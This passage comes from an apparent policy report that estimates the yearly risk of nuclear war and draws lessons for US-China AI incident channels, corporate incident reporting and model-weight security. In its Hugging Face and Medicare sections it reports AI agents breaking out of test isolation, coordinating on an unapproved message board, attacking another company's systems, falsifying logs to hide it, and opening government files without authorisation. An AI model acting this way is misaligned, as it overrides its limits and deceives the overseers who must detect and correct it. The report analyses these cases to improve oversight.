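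Hellman now prefers a simpler method, which is to find the highest and lowest believable figures for the yearly risk. He rejects 10% because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war. He rejects 0.1% because it would mean current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war. This leaves 1% as a rough middle figure, with a range of about 0.3% to 3%. He has put the question informally to about 1,000 people, and the vast majority agreed with both limits.

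Evidence supports the upper limit, but the lower one is mostly intuition. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, one would expect 60 years without a war. In *An existential discussion* (2021), Hellman and Cerf debate whether such numbers are useful. Hellman expects about ten crises as serious as the Cuban one in 1,000 years. For the yearly risk from them to be 0.1%, one in ten would have to end in full-scale war. That fraction is no lower than the bottom of the range he used in 2008 for the chance that such a crisis leads to any use of nuclear weapons, so 0.1% is hard to exclude. Vinton Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet's basic protocols, thinks people can twist such estimates to support any conclusion, and he finds the examples of luck persuasive enough without them.

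### Simulating false alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together for this to happen. Each year from 1977 to 1983, the American warning system had between 43 and 255 low-level alarms and either none or two that called for a more serious assessment. They combined these rates with a yearly chance of a major crisis (most likely 2%, at most 6%) and assumptions about how often an alarm would reach a leader and how often the leader would fire. They then ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing the unknown values from plausible ranges.

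The median yearly risk was 0.9%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. A second version assumed that leaders would fire on a false alarm only during a crisis, and its median was 0.3%. The table gives the medians for both versions, with the two changes in deployment that Barrett and colleagues tested.

| Deployment | Leaders might fire in calm times too | Leaders would fire only in a crisis |
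|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country keeps its missile submarines far from the other's coast | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries do so | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Both countries lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving the submarines helps because it gives officers more time to resolve an alarm. In the model, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average time needed to resolve one. If the average is two minutes (an invented figure), 8% of alarms are still unresolved after five minutes and about 0.06% after 15.

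The 0.9% itself deserves little weight. No leader has ever fired on a false alarm, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one, Yeltsin in 1995, who had explicitly considered it. Their method starts by treating every possible probability of firing as equally likely, then adjusts for the occasions when nobody fired. After one such occasion, it still gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader will fire, so the result is high largely because there are so few cases. The comparisons between rows are more reliable, because an error in this probability changes all the rows in much the same way. But they cover only war started by a false alarm, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute cautions against recommending these changes before studying how they would affect deliberate war.

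### Asking experts and forecasters

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. A quarter of the experts answered at least 18.5%, which is about 1% a year, the same as Hellman's figure. Another quarter answered 1% or less.

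Participants also guessed the experts' median answer. Among the experts, the third whose guesses were least accurate had a median forecast of 25%, compared with 2% for the most accurate third. This is a reason to be a little wary of the highest forecasts, but the gap may only be due to people with unusual views overestimating how many others share them.

Participants then estimated how much six new measures would cut the risk. The table gives the median answers.

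| Measure | Cut expected by experts | Cut expected by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| A review by every nuclear-armed state of how it might use its weapons by mistake | 20% | 10% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, and a pause on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% |
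| An end to the American president's sole authority to order nuclear use | 10% | 3% |
| A treaty ending production of material for bombs | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% |

Multiplying the experts' separate figures would give a cut of about 65%, so they apparently expect the measures to overlap. None of the figures is an estimate of what the Cold War measures achieved, because the new network would be added to the existing hotlines. Experts with more years in the field expected smaller reductions. A later article appears to continue this work and uses the same threshold of 10 million deaths, according to Harvard Kennedy School's seminar notice *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025).

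Older surveys don't establish a trend, because the experts were forecasting different events, which could easily account for the differences between their estimates. Converted to yearly figures by Williams and colleagues, the estimates were 0.7% for nuclear use in combat in the 1997 survey, 2.2% for any nuclear attack in 2005, and 0.1% for the death of at least a tenth of humanity in 2022.

Good forecasters can also disagree greatly about a single event. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. Their highest estimate was four million times their lowest.

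### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. If the yearly risk had been 3.8% throughout, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been 5%. The record therefore rules out any higher constant risk with 95% confidence. Barrett and colleagues did the same calculation for the 37 years after 1975 and got an upper limit of about 8%.

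These limits are far above the typical estimates from models and surveys, so the absence of nuclear war is little help in choosing between those estimates. It is even less help in showing that the risk fell. The same calculation gives a limit of 21% a year for the 13 years before the Cuban missile crisis and 4.6% for the 64 years after it, but the limits differ only because the second period is longer.

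Three invented histories show how little the war-free years can prove.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without a nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 21% |
| 2% until 1962, then 0.2% | 68% |
| 0.2% throughout | 86% |

The facts fit a yearly risk of nuclear war that fell sharply after 1962 about three times as well as one that stayed high, but they fit a risk that was low from the beginning slightly better still.

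### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a danger only from the cases that survived it. Someone who asks returning climbers how dangerous a mountain is will not hear from those who died on it.

Suppose that any nuclear war would leave nobody to study history, and imagine 1,000 worlds. After 77 years, about 96 of them would still have historians if the yearly risk were 3%, and about 926 would if it were 0.1%. Historians could only find a record without nuclear war, so some people conclude that the record is no evidence about the risk. The usual reply is that historians are much more likely to exist in a safe world, so their existence is some evidence that the risk was low.

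This dispute matters less for nuclear catastrophe as defined here, because a war that killed ten million people, or even several hundred million, would leave billions of survivors who knew about it. The bias is serious only for wars that kill nearly everyone. If one nuclear war in ten left nobody to study it, the 5% chance used to set the 3.8% limit would rise to about 5.5%.

Selection bias is a bigger problem in the study of false alarms and crises. In every known case somebody doubted the warning, refused the order or backed down, which makes people look very reliable. But a world that has had no nuclear war can't contain a case where everyone failed, so the successes of officers such as Petrov can't show how likely the next officer would be to succeed.

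### Near misses: luck or restraint

Near misses are more informative than quiet years, because they show how far events went before something stopped them. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* lists 60 incidents, including the Second World War, the only one in which a country used nuclear weapons. The paper doesn't turn the list into a probability, because historians disagree about how close each incident came to nuclear war. The list also can't show whether near misses became rarer. Its compilers searched more thoroughly for some kinds of incident than others, and they found more American incidents because the United States is more open about its past.

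The list allows a rough check on the more alarming accounts. If each of the other 59 incidents had carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them without one would have been about 5%. At 1% each, it would have been 55%. The average risk per incident was therefore probably well below 5%, although one or two incidents could have been much more dangerous. If one had carried a 30% chance of war and the rest almost none, the chance of avoiding war would still have been about 70%.

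The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benoît Pelopidas think luck played a large part in avoiding nuclear war. Sagan argues that large organisations with closely connected parts will sometimes fail in ways nobody planned for, and that extra safeguards can themselves cause failures. Pelopidas warns that people who take every peaceful ending as proof of good control will overestimate how controllable crises are.

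In one of Sagan's best examples, on 27 October 1962, the American spy-plane pilot Chuck Maultsby got lost over the Arctic and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters from Alaska went to escort him home. The American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the crisis. Sagan points out that only the discipline of the lone pilot in each cockpit controlled their use. The Soviet fighters never reached Maultsby or his escorts. Nobody in Washington had planned the flight into Soviet airspace, and the coded locks ordered that June did not cover these missiles.

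John Mueller, an American political scientist, and Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, give more credit to restraint. Mueller argues that after 1945 the leaders of the great powers did not want another world war and would have avoided one even without nuclear weapons. Tertrais argues that no incident since 1945 came close to nuclear war. Another event on the same day in October 1962 supports their view. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, they would attack the site that had fired it. When this happened, Kennedy refused to order the attack, which infuriated his military.

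But Kennedy had first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion, and in one draft of his television speech he was to announce that strikes had already taken place. He had a week to reconsider, partly because newspapers agreed to keep the crisis secret. His restraint depended on circumstances that another president might not have had.

Each side seems to be right about a different part of the system. In the known cases, national leaders who understood what was happening were consistently cautious, which is good evidence for restraint. Luck played a larger part when events depended on a lost pilot, an exhausted submarine captain or a switch in a falling bomb. Leaders' restraint is also weak protection against inadvertent war.

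A case from after the Cold War shows how hard it is to estimate probabilities from such events. In June 1999 an American general gave an order at Pristina airport in Kosovo that could have led to combat with Russian troops. His British subordinate refused, saying, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you." Hellman suggests 50% as a first estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed with the American, because one of the two officers thought the order worth the risk, but two officers are hardly a large enough sample to support any percentage.

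### What else could have lowered the risk

The two governments usually adopted measures when relations were already improving or just after a crisis had frightened them. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis. The agreements of 1971 and 1972 were made during détente, the easing of relations under Nixon and Brezhnev, and most of the later measures came as the Cold War was ending.

Simple before-and-after comparisons are misleading if governments tend to sign agreements when relations are already friendly. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% in tense years and 0.2% in friendly ones, and the agreements do nothing. If governments sign them only in friendly years, the agreements will still appear to have cut the risk by 80%. Williams and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling participants to count only an agreement's own effects and ignore anything it would reveal about relations.

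The strongest rival explanation is that dangerous crises became rarer. In October 1961, Soviet and American tanks faced each other in Berlin, and a US Army history says that tensions "nearly escalated to the point of war". The Cuban missile crisis followed a year later. The two countries have not confronted each other directly in a crisis that severe since, although the alerts of 1973 and 1983 were serious. After 1962 the leaders were more careful, and Berlin became less of a flashpoint. The agreements of the 1970s can't have caused most of this change, because most of it came before them.

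Even this evidence is weaker than it looks. If only Cuba counts as a major crisis, and such a crisis was equally likely in any of the 77 years, the chance that it would fall in the first 13 is about one in six. If Berlin counts too, the chance that both would fall in those years is about 3%, which looks much more like a real decline. But the first period ends in 1962 because of the Cuban crisis, so the calculation somewhat overstates the evidence for a decline.

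The end of the Soviet Union probably did more than any agreement to lower the risk after 1985, because it removed the main quarrel over Europe. It also created new dangers of theft and lost control. But if Mueller is right that the risk of deliberate war was low all along, neither détente nor the measures could have lowered that risk much.

The yearly risk of nuclear war in the mid-1990s was plausibly between a tenth and a half of what it had been in the early 1960s. This estimate is a judgement about crises and routes to war, and nobody can derive it from the number of years without nuclear war. Fewer crises probably account for more of the fall than the measures do. But the measures can matter more when relations are bad. A measure that halves the risk lowers it by 0.5 percentage points when the risk is 1%, and by only 0.1 when it is 0.2%.

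### Safer weapons and bolder leaders

Safer weapons could encourage governments to take more risks, as the American generals did when they moved locked weapons closer to the front. A leader who trusts the hotline and the locks might also let a crisis continue longer.

If a measure makes each crisis 20% less likely to end in catastrophe, a 25% increase in the number of crises cancels the gain. If it halves the likelihood, the number of crises would have to double. Direct crises between the United States and the Soviet Union became rarer after 1962, so there is no sign that leaders became bold enough to cancel the benefits.

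The danger that safeguards will encourage leaders to take more risks is greatest for measures that make them feel in control of a crisis. A president who has never heard of strong links, the safety switches inside warheads, is unlikely to take more risks because of them. In the survey, only 3% of the experts expected the six measures together to raise the risk, although 8% expected this from ending the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike, mainly because it might slow a response or weaken deterrence.

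### Measure by measure

Each grade below is a judgement that combines the evidence on a measure with the importance of the route it addresses. The measure's effect on the total risk is much less certain than its effect on that route.

| Measure | Effect on its own route | Effect on the total yearly risk | Has the gain lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded locks | Large, if someone else holds the codes | Small | Yes |
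| Safer warhead design and an end to routine nuclear bomber flights | Large | Small | Yes |
| Hotline | Moderate in slow crises, almost none in a false alarm | Small to moderate | In doubt |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Moderate | Small | Partly |
| Notice of missile launches | Moderate | Small | Mostly |
| Notice of exercises in Europe | Moderate | Small | Largely lost |
| Bombers off alert from 1991 | Large for accidents | Small | Yes |
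| Withdrawal of short-range weapons | Large for unauthorised use | Small to moderate | Partly |
| Ban on medium-range missiles | Moderate, by giving leaders more time | Small to moderate | No |
| Cuts in long-range weapons | Small for probability, large for damage | Small | Yes for numbers so far, no for inspections |

Warhead safety has the best evidence but still gets a low grade for its effect on the total risk. Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters how an accidental nuclear explosion before 2030 would change the chance of a catastrophe. The median respondent in both groups said it would not change. About half of the experts would raise their forecast, and roughly 15% of participants would lower theirs because the shock might push governments to act. An inadvertent nuclear attack, by contrast, would triple the median forecast in both groups.

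Their answers about accidents also show how poorly people handle very small chances. The median expert put the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere in the world before 2030 at 1%, 20 times the superforecasters' figure. If there were three accidents a year and the weapons involved all met the American design standard, the chance over the same period would be about 0.002%. Weapons in other countries may be less safe, and accidents may be more frequent than outsiders know, but some experts probably used 1% to mean "very unlikely".

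The hotline gets a higher grade than the locks because it can help in a crisis between governments, and such crises account for more of the danger. Survey participants reasoned similarly, and many cited the Cuban crisis to explain why they expected so much from better communications. Others pointed out that some states have not used the hotlines they already have.

Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* notes that the American and Russian arsenals shrank after the Cold War, while analysts kept warning of an inadvertent war between the two countries. The simulation of false alarms suggests that keeping submarines away from each other's coasts could have removed much of this danger, but the two governments never agreed to do it.

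### After relations worsened

Forecasts for 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, suggest that much of the earlier improvement did not last. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* estimated a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin that year, which the forecasters thought similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War. They considered an accident or a false alarm the most likely way for it to start. If this is right, the end of the Cold War lowered the risk only while relations stayed good. The measures may still have been working, since the same hostility might have been more dangerous without locks and safer warheads.

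The lasting gains were mostly in equipment. A lock or a strong link keeps working when two governments stop talking, and a missile sawn apart under inspection stays destroyed. Agreements that needed meetings, inspections or prompt answers lost much of their value as relations worsened, which was when they could have helped most. In the 2024 survey, participants who were more worried about nuclear war often mentioned the weakening of arms control. The median expert gave a 5% chance that fighting between Russia and the United States would cause more than 500 deaths before 2030, and thought such fighting would roughly triple the risk of a catastrophe.

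Most of today's nuclear danger may lie outside the rivalry between Russia and NATO. If a nuclear catastrophe happened before 2045, the median expert saw only a 20% to 25% chance that Russia and NATO would be the main cause. The rest was spread across China and the United States, India and Pakistan, the Korean Peninsula, Israel and Iran, and others. Some of these rivals have hotlines or launch notices, but none has the full set of measures that Washington and Moscow built up. The crisis network in the survey would cover all the nuclear-armed states, and the median expert gave it a 15% chance of being created.

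## Warning channels and incident rules for AI

Governments have started by copying for AI the nuclear measures that proved least reliable, those that depend on meetings and prompt replies. They chose these measures because they are inexpensive and don't restrict anyone's technology.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed confidence-building measures for military AI, including an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. A crewless ship that steers at a destroyer has no captain to explain the move by signal, so the two navies would need to agree beforehand on how such ships behave. In 2023 OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on similar measures for AI more broadly. The resulting list included crisis hotlines and the sharing of incident reports. By 2024 there were calls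 for a hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents.

The two governments moved more slowly. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024). Later that year they agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but they held no further formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. In May 2026, after President Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to resume talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

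### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese trade negotiators worked out the details in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. They placed the AI dialogue under their existing economic talks, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two men held a first session during those talks. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

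| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts use different names because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The White House announced that both leaders would use his replacement, "superintelligence". Beijing replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, but researchers normally use it for a system far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid sending a notice could take the narrower meaning, under which no incident of 2026 would count.

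Neither passage defines an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. She also quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who warned that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry spokesman, however, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two governments can probably run a narrow channel without settling this disagreement, as long as neither tries to expand the channel.

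On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides would compare how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Earlier he had suggested discussing how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from spreading to non-state groups. But in November he gave no start date for the channel and no procedure for handling an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

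Journalists expected the leaders to settle the details in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). The next day Bessent described an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions, which is a rule about weapons and does not advance the alert channel. It is unclear whether Bessent and He held the promised November session of the dialogue.

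The armed forces have made more visible progress in their own contacts. American and Chinese defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and a working group on encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. A memorandum on preventing accidents is moving slowly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi will have another chance to work out the details of the AI channel when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

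### Six steps

One government can notify another about an AI incident only after several earlier steps. Somebody has to detect that an AI agent did something it should not have done, and somebody has to work out whose agent it was and whether a person ordered the act. The company then has to report the incident to its own government, which judges whether it is serious enough to mention abroad. If it is, that government can notify the other, and the two can respond.

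| Step | Who has to act | Publicly settled for the US-China channel |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The company running the agent, or the victim | Nothing |
| Attribute | Mainly the company, which holds the records | Nothing |
| Report | The company | Nothing |
| Judge | The company's government | Incidents must be "serious" |
| Notify | The same government | A direct channel, with no named contacts |
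| Respond | Both governments and the company | Nothing |

Weak early steps limit how much a better communication line can help. If each of the first five steps succeeds nine times out of ten, the notice reaches the other government in 0.9^5, or 59%, of incidents. If companies detect only half of the incidents and the other steps are unchanged, the figure falls to 33%. A flawless communication line would then raise it only to 36%, while raising detection to 90% would restore the 59%. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation treats the steps as independent, though in practice an incident that is hard to detect is often hard to attribute too. Still, the two governments have so far agreed on the part of the sequence that was probably easiest to build.

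### Hugging Face, July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The agents had been taking part in a test of hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents also falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, VOA reports.

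OpenAI took nine days after the attack began to identify its agents, the last four of them after the victim had gone public. Even a perfect hotline could not have shortened this, because American officials could not have reported what OpenAI did not yet know. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

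If the target in July had been a Chinese ministry, its security staff would have seen hundreds of intruders working together from American systems and covering their tracks. The American government could truthfully have said that it had ordered no attack, but it could not have said who was responsible. Without that information, its denial would have looked the same as one from a government that had ordered the attack.

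Governments should probably be able to use the channel to ask about incidents as well as to report their own, because victims often notice a break-in before the company responsible does. A government that could ask "is this yours?" would use the channel days earlier than one that waited for a notice. To answer, the other government would need its leading AI companies to search their records quickly, and those companies would need to have kept records that their AI agents could not alter.

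### The Medicare files, June 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later.

The two dates do not show whether OpenAI was slow to detect the intrusion or slow to report it. If it knew in June, a legal deadline for reporting would help. If it discovered the intrusion only in September, the remedy is better monitoring of agents, because a deadline that starts at discovery does not speed up detection.

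This was in some ways a worse result than the one at Hugging Face, though far fewer agents took part. A large attack is easy to notice, and its victim looks for the cause. One agent that opens files and leaves may attract no attention, so the victim depends entirely on the company to learn of the intrusion. Australia is also an American ally with little reason to suspect a hostile act. If China had found the same traces in a health database on its own, it would probably have suspected American intelligence.

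A warning also becomes less useful the longer it is delayed. The agents did not spread from machine to machine in either case. If an agent did copy itself and the number of infected machines doubled every day, that number would grow 512-fold during a nine-day delay. Governments could still use a notice that arrived then, for example to block known addresses, but a notice that arrived after 84 days would be too late to prevent much of the spread.

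### What counts as serious

Experts disagree about which incidents should trigger a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The table applies these ideas and the American proposal to the two incidents, as if each victim had been in China.

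| Threshold | Hugging Face | Medicare files |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an AI agent | Met | Met |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| Threat to national security | Arguable, given the number of agents | Arguable, since a government held the files |

Chan's threshold would keep the channel free for emergencies, but it would exclude the cases where a notice does the most to prevent a misunderstanding. A break-in that has harmed nobody may look like preparation for a harmful one when it is first discovered. A low threshold would cover those cases, but break-ins of some kind may become routine as companies run more agents, and officials who receive a notice every day will stop reading them closely.

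Two levels of notice, like the split between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and the hotline, would avoid much of this. Technical staff could exchange reports of unauthorised access and pass only the most serious cases to higher officials. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both leaders should quickly be told of an incident involving nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

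Staffing for the channel is as unsettled as the alert threshold. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not identify who would answer the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thinks the channel needs dedicated technical staff, who could work in the countries' AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want senior officials and technical experts in the same delegation, and cite the stalled 2024 Geneva meeting as a warning.

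Economic officials now lead the dialogue. This helps because their talks have continued through two years of tariffs and chip restrictions, whereas China has repeatedly broken off military talks. But the people watching for intrusions work in other parts of government. An AI notice that stayed at the Treasury would not reach them, just as Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch did not reach Russian radar operators.

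### Getting companies to report

Triolo says that before a channel can work, both governments need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The September texts do not require this. Some existing laws require such reports, though for other purposes. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The law mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of a greater risk of catastrophe, so it might well not apply to an agent that opened some files. The European Union also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but to European regulators.

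Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about incidents, since disclosure can bring lawsuits, drive away customers and give competitors material for their advertising. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which they already struggle with abroad. As at Hugging Face, outsiders raised the alarm about the Chinese company Tencent. In October 2026 investigators reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent was seeking information from a map application. Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" by some agents but found no deliberate targeting, as Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports.

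Tencent also said that the activity came from tests of other companies' models. This complicates any reporting rule, because one company may build a model, another may run agents on it, and a third may own the computers. Unless the law names one of them, each can assume that another will report. The most obvious choice is the company running the agents, because it can see what they do and switch them off. But anyone can download some capable models and run them privately, and criminals who do so will not report incidents.

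Reporting rules therefore work best for accidents at large, known companies. They would still be very useful, since both 2026 incidents were accidents at such companies. Keeping reports confidential would also help, as confidentiality did at the yearly naval meetings, and Triolo expects the AI channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. But secrecy between two governments would leave other countries uninformed, including ones whose systems the agents had entered.

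*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers more of the steps than the two governments have. Under it, the two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents together. The routine work matters because officials who have argued over small cases already know each other when a large one comes. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests beginning with misuse by non-state groups and includes measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents. That is a sensible place to start because both governments want to stop such groups, but accidents caused by their own companies are harder to discuss and more likely to cause a quarrel.

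### How this differs from the nuclear case

A nuclear-armed government usually knew where its weapons were and what it had ordered its forces to do. Even when the submarine B-59 was out of contact in October 1962, Soviet leaders knew that they had sent it and roughly what it could do. In the AI cases, the government did not own the agents, and the company that did had not known for days or longer that they had attacked anyone.

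An honest notice was also easier to check in the nuclear case, as with Johnson's 1967 message about the American carriers. After an AI incident, the best evidence is in a private company's records, which would be doubtful if any logs had been falsified. A government could make its account more credible by doing something the victim can check, such as having the company stop its agents at an announced time. If the intrusions stopped at that time, the victim would know that the company controlled the agents, but not that the break-in had been an accident.

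The channel could even do harm if officials expect too much of it. Suppose China finds an intrusion and puts the chance of a deliberate American attack at 30%. If it believes that Washington promptly announces nine out of ten accidents, silence raises that estimate to 81%. But if companies have identified only one accident in ten by that stage, silence should raise it only to 32%. China would greatly overestimate the chance of an attack if it assumed the first rate when the second was true. The evidence from July suggests that a week of silence is very weak evidence of an attack, and both governments should tell each other so before the channel opens.

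How much these measures could lower the yearly risk depends on how often such incidents occur and how governments react. In another invented example, two incidents a year between the United States and China look like attacks, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a war that kills millions, so the yearly risk is 0.2%. If a notice always prevents the misunderstanding, a channel that works in 33% of incidents cuts the risk to about 0.13%, and one that works in 59% cuts it to about 0.08%.

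A warning channel helps only with misunderstandings between governments. It does not stop anyone from using AI to make a biological weapon or keep an agent inside its test environment, though it could limit the damage from an escaped agent if the warning came early enough. Most American experts expect little more from the two governments for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations allow, and Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

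## Access locks, pauses and computing limits for AI

Locks, slower procedures and limits on numbers might keep a dangerous model away from criminals or slow a company that is building the next one too quickly, which warning channels can't do. But the nuclear versions of these measures depended on conditions that AI often lacks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often note that AI is software and hard to detect, that it changes faster than nuclear weapons did, and that private companies lead its development. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it helps to know why a successful nuclear measure would fail for AI.

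### Guarding the model file

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run the model. Companies therefore encrypt the weights, limit which employees can reach them and watch for unusual data transfers. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Judging by that figure, the search was thorough, but nobody knows how many issues remain.

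A permissive action link is built into the weapon, so a stolen warhead stays locked. The main protections for an AI model restrict access to its file, so a stolen copy works as well for a thief as for the company that trained it. Copying leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice the theft. It also can't switch off the copy afterwards.

One theft can therefore create a danger that lasts for years. Suppose five companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has a 5% chance of having one stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 23% in a year (1 − 0.95^5) and 92% over ten years. To keep the ten-year figure below 10%, each company would have to keep its yearly chance to about 0.2%. A stolen model loses some of its value with age. If defenders have much better models two years later, they may already have repaired the software flaws that the stolen one can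 find. Better models may help defenders less if the stolen one helps someone make a biological weapon, because vaccines and treatments can take longer to develop than software repairs.

Guarding the weights also doesn't protect the ideas behind them. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to Hatz, he concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even under similar security, and that rival teams would stay close behind. Securing the weights is still worthwhile, because a thief gets a finished model at once, while a rival who learns the ideas must still find the chips and train one. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure clusters to protect the ideas.

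### Restricted release

A company can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. It can then check who is asking, refuse some requests and withdraw access. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety rules. When OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, the public version refused advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

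This resembles a headquarters that unlocks some weapons and leaves the rest locked, but the company's judgement is harder. A warhead lock only has to check a code, while an AI company has to tell an attacker from a security engineer who needs the same information to repair a flaw. It has to do this across a huge number of requests, and it will sometimes refuse honest users or help dishonest ones.

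Restrictions could also encourage companies to take more risks, as locks encouraged American generals to move weapons forward. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' mathematical model of technology races, in which investing in safety can raise total risk because developers respond by deploying less mature systems sooner.

### Chips that need a licence
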